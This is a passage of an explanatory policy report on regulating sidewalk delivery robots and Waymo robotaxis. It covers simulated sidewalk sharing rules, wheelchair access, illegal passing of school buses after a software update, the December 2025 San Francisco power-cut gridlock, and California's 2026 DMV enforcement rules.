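Tan and Guan also tested each part of the managed arrangement separately, on a fairly busy 3-metre-wide sidewalk with 15 robots an hour.

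| Rules in force | Close encounters per hour | Change from free sharing |
|---|---|---|
| None (free sharing) | 0.038 | – |
| Speed cap only | 0.046 | +21% |
| Duty to yield only | 0.027 | −29% |
| Limit on robot numbers only | 0.026 | −32% |
| All three | 0.032 | −16% |

The speed cap backfired because a slower robot spends longer among pedestrians. At 1.79 metres per second, a robot covers the 50 metres in 28 seconds, but at 1.0 metre per second it takes 50 seconds. If ten people are walking in each direction along the stretch at any moment, all at 1.34 metres per second, the faster robot meets an average of 17.5 oncoming people and overtakes 2.5, for a total of 20. The slower robot meets an average of 23.4 oncoming people and is overtaken by 3.4, for a total of about 27.

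Each of these extra encounters is less dangerous, though, because the slower robot has less than a third of the kinetic energy and can stop in a much shorter distance. The simulation counts close encounters without measuring how badly each might hurt someone, so its result is a reason to combine a speed cap with a duty to yield, but a poor reason to drop the cap.

Some of the other figures are less reliable. The limit on robot numbers appears to work best, with a 32% reduction, yet a limit of 15 an hour removes no robots from a sidewalk that has exactly 15. Each figure rests on only ten draws, so chance may account for part of that reduction and part of the 29% for yielding. When managed sharing and a lane had similar results, the winning arrangement came first in as few as 40% of draws.

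The simulation also assumes that every robot yields every time. When Tan and Guan lowered compliance to 70%, close encounters under managed sharing rose by 22%. On the sidewalk in the table, the same increase would raise the close-encounter figure with all three rules in force from 0.032 to 0.039, slightly worse than with no rules. An operator's software would have to be very reliable for the three rules to be worthwhile.

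The calibration depends on one campus, where most pedestrians were young and used to robots, and the paper misreports some of the evidence. It gives the path widths in Arizona as 2 to 4 metres, but they ranged from about 2.1 to 6.4. It reports 1.07 encounters per robot-hour, but that is the rate per hour of video (201 encounters in 187 hours), and about 16 robots passed in a typical hour. This mistake affects every arrangement alike, so it should distort the totals more than the rankings. The paper also says that people in Pittsburgh "routinely" stepped into the street, but the observers described a single case.

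A larger problem is that the simulated sidewalk has no intersections, which is where the Arizona encounters clustered. The model is useful for showing how the rules interact, but a city should not use its percentages to choose between a permit and a painted lane.

### When a stopped robot is in the way

On a narrow sidewalk, the 1.5-metre yielding rule would make a delivery robot stop for everyone who passes. A typical robot is 0.55 metres wide, so on a 1.8-metre sidewalk it leaves people at most 1.25 metres to pass.

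Whether a wheelchair user can get past a stopped robot depends on where the robot stops. Tan and Guan give the minimum clear width under the Americans with Disabilities Act as 0.915 metres for one wheelchair and 1.525 metres for two to pass each other. The 1.25 metres beside the robot is enough for one wheelchair but not two.

| Sidewalk width | Gap beside a robot at the edge | Gap on each side of a robot in the middle |
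|---|---|---|
| 1.8 m | 1.25 m: one wheelchair | 0.625 m: none |
| 2.4 m | 1.85 m: two can pass | 0.925 m: one, with a centimetre to spare |
| 3.0 m | 2.45 m: two can pass | 1.225 m: one |

A lamppost or café seating can make a wide sidewalk as tight as the narrowest one in the table. A robot that stops in the middle of a 1.8-metre sidewalk obeys the yielding rule but still blocks the way. A wheelchair user in Pittsburgh gave the robots five out of five for safety because "they won't move again until the other thing has moved." She had met one on a crosswalk, where there was room to pass. On a narrow sidewalk, the same programming produces a stand-off because the robot waits for her to move and she has no room to get past it.

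Many people who use mobility aids can't get past obstacles of this kind, even when people on foot can. *Accessibility for Whom?* (2025) asked people who use mobility aids which sidewalk barriers they could confidently pass. Only 6% of motorized wheelchair users said they could pass a bike parked in the middle of the sidewalk, and 20% said they could manage a missing curb ramp. The bike figure is a rough guide to robots, because a bike has a different shape and stays where someone left it. The curb ramp figure is a closer comparison, because a wheelchair user can't use a ramp that a robot is blocking.

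Direct evidence about encounters between disabled people and robots is scarce. The Pittsburgh observers rarely saw anyone with a mobility aid near a robot, and the wheelchair user's rating is one person's opinion. The press has reported some bad encounters, including a collision between a robot and a West Hollywood man who has cerebral palsy. The New Jersey Bicycle and Pedestrian Resource Center cites a September 2025 news report of that collision.

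According to Starship's *Accessibility and Robot Delivery* (2026), the company's robots now recognise wheelchairs and become more cautious near them. If a robot meets a wheelchair user on a narrow path, it announces that a human operator is taking over and then reverses out of the way. Reversing is the right response to the stand-off, but Starship does not say how long the operator takes to respond. It also says that a quarter of its regular customers in Britain are disabled or live with someone who is, so some of the people whom a blocked sidewalk hinders most also benefit from the deliveries.

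Blind people may not know that a robot is there. In tests with the charity Guide Dogs UK, guide dogs treated the robots like street furniture. Starship wants its robots to recognise a cane and introduce themselves, but admits that they cannot yet do so reliably. Its competitor Coco sends the obstacle data that its robots collect to the app BlindSquare, Gioino (2026) reported in *Your delivery robot will now offer the blind real-time, on-the-ground eyes*. That could warn someone about scaffolding ahead, but it does not help a robot recognise a cane.

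A yielding rule could cover the blocked wheelchair user by requiring a robot to stop and leave at least 0.915 metres clear beside it, or to back out if it could not. On a sidewalk narrower than about 1.5 metres, a robot of the usual width could not leave that gap even at the edge, so it would have to use another route or back out whenever it met a wheelchair.

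## Robotaxis, pedestrians and school buses

Robotaxis are driverless cars that carry paying passengers. They travel much faster around people than delivery robots do, and they are subject to much older laws. Traffic codes assign duties to a driver, so legislators have had to decide who holds those duties when nobody is driving. A 2017 Texas law treats the owner of the automated driving system as the operator when police or courts assess whether the car obeyed traffic laws. For most robotaxis in Austin, that owner is Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company, Alphabet.

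When a Waymo illegally passes a school bus in Austin, the violation notice goes by mail to the registered owner, Waymo LLC, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*. Police have had more trouble ticketing Waymos at the roadside. In September 2025, two officers in San Bruno, California, pulled one over for an illegal U-turn and spoke through a speaker to an employee, who apologized. State law at the time gave them no way to cite a car without a driver, according to Bindley's (2025) *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*.

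### Obeying the code and driving well

These laws establish who is responsible for a breach, but not how well the car must drive. US states that allow robotaxis generally require them to follow the same written traffic code as everyone else. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to write safety principles that aim to make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The vehicles must also travel legally, which the Act defines as an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction, so a vehicle can meet this standard despite an occasional breach.

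The two standards can lead to different decisions. Chris Ludwick, a senior director at Waymo, gave Bindley the example of a delivery truck stopped in the lane. Drivers may not cross a double yellow line or obstruct traffic. A human would go around the truck, and Waymos now do the same. The written code doesn't resolve the conflict between the two rules, but a careful and competent driver would check for oncoming cars and pass.

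In other cases the British standard is stricter. In January 2026 a Waymo struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) recorded that the child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV at drop-off time, with other children and a crossing guard nearby. Waymo reported minor injuries. In KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, University of San Francisco researcher Riggs pointed out that Waymos keep to the speed limit, unlike many people in school zones, and that a faster car would have done more harm. Keeping to the limit satisfies that part of the code, but the British standard would also require the car to go slower past those parked cars if a careful driver would have done so.

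At a four-way stop, the written code leaves much to drivers. In most US states the first car to stop goes first, and when two stop together, the one on the left yields to the one on the right. If four cars stop together, each has another on its right, so under the rule all of them must wait. Even two drivers may disagree about who stopped first. People resolve this by making eye contact, waving or edging into the intersection to show that they mean to go.

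A robotaxi has no driver to look at or wave to, so it has to communicate through movement. For years, Bindley writes, a Waymo that reached a stop sign at the same time as another car let the other car go first. But at a multilane four-way stop in San Francisco in late 2025, a Waymo pulled away alongside the car next to it instead of waiting its turn. A strict reading of the traffic code forbids this, but many competent drivers do it because a second car moving beside the first may not delay anyone.

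### If the car always stops

Pedestrians could exploit a car that always yields to them. *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) uses game theory to analyze how far they might do so. It starts with the choice a pedestrian makes at a crosswalk today, which Scientific American's *How Pedestrians Will Defeat Autonomous Vehicles* describes as a game of chicken. Crossing at once saves time but risks a collision, because the driver may be distracted or unwilling to yield. Where drivers rarely yield, the risk is higher and pedestrians wait.

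A self-driving car removes most of that risk. The pedestrian knows that it is sober and attentive, and that its makers have programmed it to avoid hitting people. In the go-or-yield game, the chance that the car goes falls to zero, so going is always better for the pedestrian than waiting. Pedestrians would therefore cross whenever they like, even without the right-of-way. In Millard-Ball's model, the pedestrian yielded to an ordinary car but crossed in front of a self-driving one, according to UC Santa Cruz's *driving change*. He had not tried this in person.

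A simple calculation, separate from Millard-Ball's model, shows why this would matter most in busy districts. Suppose pedestrians reach a crossing at random, at an average rate of *r* per second, never wait, and each take *T* seconds to clear the car's path. A car that always yields then waits an average of (e^(*rT*) − 1)/*r* − *T* seconds for the crossing to clear. The waits below are for a *T* of five seconds.

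| Pedestrians arriving | Average wait per crossing |
|---|---|
| One every 30 seconds | 0.4 seconds |
| One every 5 seconds | 3.6 seconds |
| One every 2 seconds | 17 seconds |
| One every second | 2 minutes 22 seconds |

The delay from yielding to pedestrians is trivial on a quiet street. Where the delay is already long, doubling the flow of pedestrians from one every two seconds to one every second makes it eight times as long. Human drivers get through such crowds partly because they edge forward and pedestrians wait.

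Millard-Ball describes three ways a city might end up:

- Pedestrian supremacy. People walk where they like in the centre, and cars drop their passengers at the edge. Dense districts grow denser because walking is faster than driving.
- Regulatory response. Governments ticket people who cross illegally, put up fences and barriers, and hold pedestrians liable for more of the crashes.
- Human drivers. People keep driving themselves because a self-driving car takes too long, even though they could read or watch films in it.

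Regulators would respond with a campaign against jaywalking like that of the 1920s, this time to stop pedestrians who no longer feared cars from obstructing them.

### What has happened since

*Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (Millard-Ball, 2016) sets the gridlock in 2050, when self-driving cars are the norm in Manhattan, San Francisco and downtown Phoenix. Waymo already operates in San Francisco and downtown Phoenix, but its whole fleet had 4,488 vehicles in November 2026 (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*), so someone who steps in front of a Waymo may still have a human driver coming in the next lane. The strong form of the prediction therefore remains untested, and reliable counts of how often people step out in front of robotaxis are hard to find.

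Waymo's own decisions provide some indirect evidence that constant yielding causes problems. Ludwick told Bindley that the company has been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive," which he called necessary for expanding in San Francisco because the city is so busy. Cars that are too passive become disruptive, he said. One regular passenger avoided taking Waymos downtown after hers sat for several minutes behind a double-parked car, but she now finds that they manoeuvre at least as well as an Uber driver. Ludwick was talking about traffic in general, so his remarks don't show that pedestrians were to blame.

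Marc Schreiber, a San Francisco pedestrian, noticed the change at a crosswalk when a Waymo stopped for him but began accelerating as soon as he was past its front end. This caught him off guard, and he preferred the old behaviour, which had left him a wider margin.

This suggests a fourth outcome, beyond Millard-Ball's three, in which the operator makes the car less cautious. His model treats the car's caution as fixed, but Waymo can change it with a software update and has a commercial reason to do so. A company can shorten the pause after a pedestrian has passed, or have the car creep forward to discourage the next one, but it cannot plausibly threaten to run anyone over, so a person who steps out boldly enough should still be able to make the car yield.

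Waymo reported that its fleet, which had covered 100 million driverless miles, had 91% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers. This is strong evidence about the cars' overall safety, but it doesn't show much about the assertive setting because the figure combines miles driven before and after the change.

### Why Waymos drove past school buses

When a school bus stops for children, its red lights flash and an arm with a stop sign swings out. Texas drivers must come to a complete stop and normally stay there until the bus moves again, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*. This rule ought to be one of the easier ones to program, because drivers must always stop and don't have to negotiate who goes first, as they do at a four-way stop.

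On September 22, 2025, a Waymo in Atlanta came out of a side street toward the right side of a stopped school bus. The car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, close to children getting off, and continued down the road past the stop arm on the bus's left side. NHTSA opened an investigation on October 17. The agency noted that Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week and judged that there had probably been other incidents (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

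In Austin, cameras on the school district's buses recorded 19 violations by Waymo cars between the start of the school year in August and November 14. In one, a Waymo drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a letter from the district's lawyers to Waymo, put the average at 1.5 violations a week. It demanded that Waymo take its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon until the company could guarantee that they would obey the law.

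Waymo explained the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the regulator, NHTSA. The company had designed its cars to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A software release dated August 20, which Waymo deployed widely in mid-September, changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus would sometimes calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on to clear the road, breaking its duty to yield to the bus by waiting.

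The fault came from combining the two features, each of which was reasonable on its own. The feature for priority vehicles had caused no such trouble before the August release, and better predictions of other drivers' movements should normally make a car safer. Waymo estimated that all 3,067 recalled vehicles had the fault. Some human drivers also pass school buses, but they do so for separate reasons, and most drivers stop. A fault in shared software puts every car in the fleet at risk of making the same mistake in the same situation.

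### Whether the fix worked

Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October, and the company installed new software on all the affected cars between November 5 and November 17. After the update, the cars no longer prioritized clearing the road over staying stopped for a school bus. Waymo filed the formal recall on December 10, when all the affected cars already had the new software.

The district wrote in its letter that five of the 19 violations came after Waymo said on November 5 that updates were in place. These five are weak evidence against the fix, because they happened before the company had finished installing it. Later violations are stronger evidence. On December 1 a Waymo passed a bus that had been standing with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute, according to Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*. Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD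 parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* reported four more between December 11 and January 12, which brought the total to 24. Another came on January 14.

That makes six violations in just over eight weeks, or about 0.7 a week, roughly half the earlier rate. The improvement was smaller than it looks because those weeks included Thanksgiving and the winter break, when few school buses run.

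Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault in the recall, but Austin alone had recorded 19 violations that autumn, so at least seven had another cause or one that Waymo had not yet traced. By January the company was working with the district to collect data on different patterns of bus lights, which suggests that the cars did not always recognise the signals.

The January 12 violation involved a mistake by a remote worker. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal body that investigates accidents, reconstructs the event from video. An empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. While it waited, three cars passed the bus in another lane, and the Waymo sent a remote worker the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car went by. The worker, in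 Novi, Michigan, answered "No," and the Waymo drove past the extended stop arms, followed by one more car. The November update could not have prevented this, because the software had already stopped and requested help, and the worker gave the wrong answer.

Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus that morning were ordinary passenger cars. In Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026), Waymo's safety chief said that its cars now do better around school buses than human drivers do and that none of the incidents under investigation involved a collision. Austin's figures cannot settle the comparison. The district issued more than 7,000 violations to all vehicles between August and mid-January, and Waymo's 24 were about a third of 1% of them. Its cars did better than average only if they accounted for more than that share of all encounters with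 stopped buses. NHTSA asked Waymo for the number of encounters in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025).

The district's police instead compare how often violators reoffend. Assistant Chief Travis Pickford told Fox 7 Austin that about 98% of those who received a violation in the first semester did not receive a second. This comparison is a little unfair to Waymo, because its many cars drive all day under one owner's name, while a typical driver meets few school buses. But a ticket can change a person's behaviour by the next morning, whereas Waymo needed eight weeks from the first known incident of this kind to finish updating its fleet, and the violations continued after the update.

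The school bus incidents continued into the spring, including one on March 25. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had fixed the problem. Most of the incidents it had identified came after Waymo finished the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The period after the update was longer, so this does not mean that the cars got worse. Outsiders cannot work out a rate because NHTSA has kept the total confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

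Waymo says it has had no school bus citations since March. If so, its later changes worked much better than the November update, even allowing for the summer holidays. However, a citation usually depends on a camera or a witness, so some violations may have gone uncited. On November 30 the company recalled all of its driverless vehicles over two other faults, including a failure to stay stopped when police used hand signals to hold them.

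### Who chooses the setting

A robotaxi that drives too cautiously gets stuck behind delivery trucks and holds up the traffic behind it. Driving more assertively gets it through, but leaves pedestrians a smaller safety margin and may bend rules that others rely on. Waymo has not linked the school bus fault to its assertive setting, but both involve a choice between keeping traffic moving and staying still. How assertive a robotaxi should be depends on the rule. Some assertiveness helps at a four-way stop, where following the written rule can leave everyone waiting. No benefit of passing a stopped school bus could justify the risk, so the software should put the duty to stay stopped above every other consideration.

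The company now makes this choice. Waymo's managers decided how assertive the cars should be, an internal safety committee decided when to send out the school bus update, and another internal board decided on a recall. School districts in Austin and Atlanta asked the company not to offer rides during pickup and drop-off hours, according to Education Week (2026). Waymo had already said it would not suspend service in Austin, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

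Federal agencies mostly act after an incident. The National Transportation Safety Board can recommend changes but not order them, and safety researcher Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected its final report to take 12 to 24 months. NHTSA can demand answers and press for a recall, but no federal rule requires a company to get approval for a new driving setting before using it on the road. A regulator could leave lane changes and four-way stops to the company and still require a test of the absolute duties before each major release. Such a test might have caught the problem in the August 2025 software before its release at the start of a school year.

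## Robotaxis in emergencies and power cuts

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic signals went dark along major streets. Drivers must treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and Waymo had programmed its robotaxis to do the same. The robotaxis crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025).

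At some of those signals, a car sent a "confirmation check" to a remote worker and waited for an answer before crossing. Waymo had introduced the checks early on as a precaution, and they had worked in smaller outages. This time requests arrived faster than staff could answer them, and cars waited in intersections and traffic lanes. A resident told Fortune (2025) that five Waymos were crowding the intersection outside his apartment and that his Uber driver had to swerve through them to pick him up.

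City dispatchers had trouble reaching Waymo. They called 31 times to get cars moved and once waited on hold for 53 minutes, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a hearing. Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually contacted Waymo's chief executive to demand that the robotaxis leave the streets. Waymo paused its service, told the cars to pull over and brought them back to its depots in waves.

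The Assembly paper counts 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, about one for every four or five of the 7,000 crossings at dark signals. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) describes more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, which is probably a misreading, because one car can stop many times and Waymo's recall that month covered only 3,067 cars nationwide. Workers had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand according to SFCTA, or 64 according to Moe and Andrews in Issues in Science and Technology. First responders moved at least two of them.

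Waymo attributes the gridlock mainly to the dark signals, which also held up human drivers. The number of robotaxi stops isn't enough to determine how much the cars added to the gridlock. Knowing how long the stops lasted would help, but at a city hearing in March 2026 Waymo declined to say how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic.

### How a cautious rule stopped a fleet

The state's vehicle code required the cars only to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. Waymo added the confirmation check, which caused the problem. Moe and Andrews write instead that the cars treated dark signals exactly as the rules require, and that the code doesn't address what happens when a whole fleet does so at once.

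A half-minute check with company staff is harmless when one robotaxi makes it on a quiet street. Human drivers at a dark signal decide for themselves, but putting more robotaxis on the road adds requests without adding people to answer them, unless the company also hires more staff.

A simple model with invented numbers shows how a power cut can overwhelm a robotaxi fleet's remote staff. Suppose the staff can answer 20 requests a minute, and on an ordinary day each moving car requests help once every 100 minutes. A fleet of 800 cars then sends eight requests a minute, well within the staff's capacity. In a power cut, each moving car requests help once every ten minutes, so the fleet starts by sending 80 a minute and a queue forms. Cars in the queue stand in the road and send no new requests. The queue stops growing when 600 cars are in it, because the 200 still moving send only 20 requests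 a minute.

| Fleet size | Requests a minute at the start of the power cut | Cars still moving once the queue settles | Cars stopped | Wait for an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 15 | Nearly all | Very few | Short |
| 400 | 40 | 200 | 200 | 10 minutes |
| 800 | 80 | 200 | 600 | 30 minutes |

The staff can keep 200 cars moving whatever the fleet's size, so any cars beyond 200 end up stopped. This may be why the checks caused little trouble while Waymo's fleet was small. The jam also builds quickly. In the fleet of 800, about 380 cars would have stopped after ten minutes.

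Either doubling the staff or halving the number of requests would keep 400 cars moving. Waymo chose to reduce the requests, saying that new software would give its cars information about regional outages so that they could cross dark intersections more decisively. This should help in the next power cut, but it might not be enough in another kind of disaster. Philip Koopman, the Carnegie Mellon safety researcher, asked, "What if this had been an earthquake?" and called the jam an "operational management failure."

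In the real jam, some robotaxis were blocking others, which the model leaves out. If workers answer requests in the order they arrive, they may clear a car to go while the one in front of it is still waiting. Smith argues in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that staff may have to free particular cars first, which is difficult for a system that treats each car as independent. He has also seen poor systems for ranking and assigning requests elsewhere in the industry, and he thinks they can cause much longer delays than a staff shortage alone. Smith was partly speculating about the cause. In its explanation, Waymo confirmed the backlog but did not describe how it ranked the requests.

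Waymo described the scale of the outage as unusual. Missy Cummings, director of George Mason University's Autonomy and Robotics Center, disagreed. In Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), she said, "This is not an edge case," because California loses power all the time.

### Blocked ambulances and fire crews

A human driver who hears a siren is supposed to pull over, but a robotaxi waiting for remote assistance may not move. At least three Waymos directly hindered emergency services during the power cut, according to SFCTA. An ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes, and firefighters found robotaxis in their path on the way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut.

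San Francisco officials had been complaining about such stops for almost three years. In January 2023 the city's transportation authority asked state regulators not to let Waymo operate commercially across the whole city, citing 911 calls about driverless cars that had stopped in traffic, some for minutes and others for hours. In August 2023 cars from Cruise, a robotaxi company funded by General Motors, blocked emergency crews and froze at intersections, and one collided with a fire truck.

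Robotaxis also get in the way when there is no power cut. After a gunman killed three people outside an Austin bar, a bystander's video showed a Waymo blocking an ambulance and other first responders. The police news site OFFICER.com describes the video beside its 2026 reprint of a Los Angeles Times article, *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles*. The description doesn't include how long the delay lasted or whether it affected any of the victims. The site also reports that a Nashville officer had to move a Waymo out of a downtown intersection.

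These cases show that a crew blocked by a robotaxi has fewer options than one blocked by a human driver. A firefighter can shout at a driver or wave them onto the curb, but with an empty car the crew has to reach someone at the company or move the car themselves. At the March hearing, San Francisco officials and Waymo agreed that the company relied too much on first responders to remove its disabled cars. Smith calls this work a public subsidy to the industry. The cases don't show that robotaxis block ambulances more often than human drivers do, since nobody films the many cars that pull over properly.

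In July 2026 NHTSA, the federal vehicle regulator, warned robotaxi companies to keep their cars from blocking first responders and wanted changes by the end of the month, according to Newsradio 600 KOGO's *NHTSA Sends Warning To Robotaxi Companies* (2026). On September 14 San Diego's city council called for more safeguards, according to Trevellyan's *San Diego City Council calls for more safeguards surrounding robotaxis* (2026). Voice of San Diego's *City Council Wants a Say on Waymo* (2026) reports that the council's resolution was unanimous and urged state leaders to let cities decide whether and how driverless cars may operate. San Diego had to ask because California regulates robotaxis at state level.

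### California's rules from July 2026

California's legislature had already responded to San Francisco's complaints by passing AB 1777 in 2024. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues robotaxi permits, adopted detailed rules under that law on April 28, 2026.

Accounts differ on when police could start using the main new tool, a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance." The Assembly paper gives January 1, 2026, but the rules in the California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* give July 1. The package that the DMV adopted in April included the official form for the notices. The new duties toward first responders also began on July 1.

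#### Notices to the manufacturer

An officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law can now write a notice to the manufacturer. The notice must record the alleged violation, the date, time and place, the license plate, and confirmation that the car was driving itself. At a traffic stop, the officer leaves the notice in the car with the registration and insurance papers. The manufacturer has 72 hours to send it to the DMV, or 24 hours if the officer marked it for priority review because the car's driving looked dangerous.

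After a traffic stop, the DMV therefore depends on the company to report its own violation. The Assembly paper points out that the police don't have to send the DMV a copy and have no clear way to check whether the company did. For violations seen in other circumstances, the officer must send copies to the DMV and the manufacturer. Requiring this after traffic stops as well would be easy.

#### Thirty seconds to answer

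A company must staff an emergency phone line whenever its cars are on public roads, and someone who knows the car's situation must pick up within 30 seconds. An official beside a car must be able to reach the staff just as quickly through a voice link. The staff must be able to immobilize the car, let the official move it, or have it move as the official directs.

Under this rule, the 53-minute hold on December 20 would have been a clear breach. But the rule applies only to calls from officials, so a company could meet the deadline by moving workers from handling the cars' requests to answering the phones, which would make the queue of stopped cars grow faster.

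#### Emergency geofences

Emergency officials can now send a robotaxi company a geofence, an electronic boundary around an area that its vehicles must leave or avoid. The company must direct its fleet to do so within two minutes of receiving the message. The order lasts as long as the official specifies. It spares fire crews from dealing with each car separately.

The company has two minutes to send the instruction, but the rule sets no deadline for the cars to leave. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), cars already inside must still exit, and a company may lose its permit for violations. A car stuck behind other stopped cars can't leave even if the instruction arrives promptly. In the model above, nearly half of the fleet would be stopped ten minutes into the power cut, so officials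 would have to send the order almost at once.

They would also have to prepare in advance, because after an agency tells a company that it wants to use geofences, the company has 30 business days to provide the necessary information. A fire department that waits until an earthquake to tell the company may have no way to send an order when it needs one.

#### Manual override

The DMV's announcement lists access to manual override systems among the new requirements, but the rule applies only to cars that have such a system. Police and firefighters must be able to use it to immobilize or move the car, and the company must train them. Companies may still build cars without an override. This matters most when the phone network fails, because remote staff can't help then and an override may be the only quick way to move the car.

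#### Cuts to the fleet

Before these rules, the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit. When Cruise's cars were blocking streets in August 2023, the department considered either step too drastic and negotiated a voluntary 50% cut in the company's fleet. The DMV revoked Cruise's permit that autumn, after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian 20 feet and the company faced claims that it had misrepresented the crash.

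The DMV can now order such a cut itself, for a particular area or for everywhere the company operates. It can also restrict a company's hours, roads or weather conditions, or require a person in the car. If it finds an "imminent hazard," it can impose the restriction immediately, and a request for a hearing doesn't delay it. The rules set no maximum fleet size in advance, so the DMV would normally reduce a fleet only after something had gone wrong.

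### Do notices change anything?

The notices carry no specified penalty, which is the most obvious objection to them. A human driver pays fines for tickets and loses their license after enough of them, but according to the Assembly paper, it is unclear what the DMV would do with a notice.

Even actual fines may be too small to matter. San Francisco gave Waymo 8,309 parking tickets totaling $957,008 between January 2025 and July 17, 2026, according to *Waymo Slapped With About 8,300 Traffic tickets in 18 Months* (Herger, 2026). That is about $115 a ticket. Waymo was making over a million passenger trips a month in California by September 2025, so the fines cost it about five cents a trip across the state. Despite the fines, the number of tickets rose from about 11 a day in 2025 to 21 a day in 2026, though some of that increase may reflect a larger fleet.

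In July 2026, a San Francisco supervisor called for fines on companies whose cars interfere with emergency operations, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response* (2026). A fine for delaying an ambulance would have to be far larger than a parking ticket to change how many staff a company hires.

Notices could still be useful as a record. Companies must now report their mileage every quarter, so the DMV can work out notices per million miles and see whether a company is improving. One illegal U-turn proves little, but a company would find it hard to explain forty in a month as bad luck. A DMV spokesman told the Los Angeles Times that repeated noncompliance, or a failure to correct the problem, could lead the department to restrict or suspend a permit. There seems to be no public count of the notices police have issued since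 July, so it is hard for outsiders to judge whether the record is having any effect.

On November 11, 2026, the DMV restricted Waymo's permit, barring it from California's freeways and citing an imminent hazard. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reported that three Waymos had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. Another had tried to pass highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic on Highway 280. Waymo said that nobody was hurt in the construction zone and that there were no collisions.

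Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the company then paused freeway rides in all its markets, although the order covered only California. Rivers reported that one of the two faults behind Waymo's November 30 recall was its cars entering closed freeway lanes. The restriction may not have caused the recall, since federal law requires a recall for a safety defect in any case. But losing freeway access costs a taxi company far more than a parking ticket, and the ban took effect before any hearing.

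The new rules also require quarterly reports on "immobilizations," the first of which should cover July to September 2026. They will include how long each car stood still, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle, and whether several cars from the same company stopped at once. However, a stop counts only if the car can't continue and a person has to retrieve or drive it. On December 20 that was true of about 64 of the 1,593 long stops, or 4%. Most cars that sat in an intersection for ten minutes and then drove on would not appear in the report. The DMV should count every stop of two minutes or more in a traffic lane, which the company's data evidently makes possible.

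### Staffing minimums and permits for large fleets

None of the July 2026 duties directly prevents the overload that started the San Francisco jam. Moe and Andrews suggest that regulators could require backup capacity for emergencies, or a minimum ratio of remote staff to cars, similar to minimum staffing in air traffic control towers. They compare robotaxi fleets to phone companies, which must keep backup power under federal rules because the public depends on them. Cummings wants federal training and certification standards for the remote workers.

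A minimum ratio of remote workers to cars would be easy to check, but regulators would first have to know what ratio is adequate. At the March hearing, Waymo declined to disclose its own. The company in the model above would need four times as many remote workers to keep all 800 cars moving in a power cut, and nine-tenths of them would be idle on a normal day. A fixed ratio would also fail to reward a company for software that needs less remote help. A better rule would limit how long a car may wait in a traffic lane and let the company choose between more staff, fewer requests for help and a smaller fleet.

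In the summer of 2026, California was considering a bill that would put new duties on robotaxi companies concerning their remote staff, the local technicians who deal with incidents, and emergency response (California State Assembly, *SB 1246*, 2026). The state Senate had passed it 27 to 9 before an Assembly committee took it up on July 1.

Smith has pushed for four years to add a minimum standard to the industry's definition of a "minimal risk condition", the state that an automated car should reach when it can't complete its trip. He doubts that a car should be called highly automated if it simply pauses in a live traffic lane where a human would not.

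Koopman and Cummings have both argued that an operator should need an additional permit once its fleet passes a certain size. In California, a company must apply to amend its permit before it drives in new areas, on new types of road or at new hours, or before it raises its cars' top speed by more than 15 miles per hour. It does not have to apply before adding cars. Waymo could therefore double its fleet on the same streets without having to show that its remote staff could support the extra cars, even though those cars might just stand still in the road during a power cut.

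Koopman also wants Waymo to hold mock disaster drills at its testing facilities and invite city officials. A state could require such a drill before permitting a larger fleet. The company would simulate dark traffic lights for every car it wants to run, send the resulting requests to the staff on an ordinary Saturday shift, and report how long the last car waited for a response.

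## Drones and aircraft that do not broadcast their position

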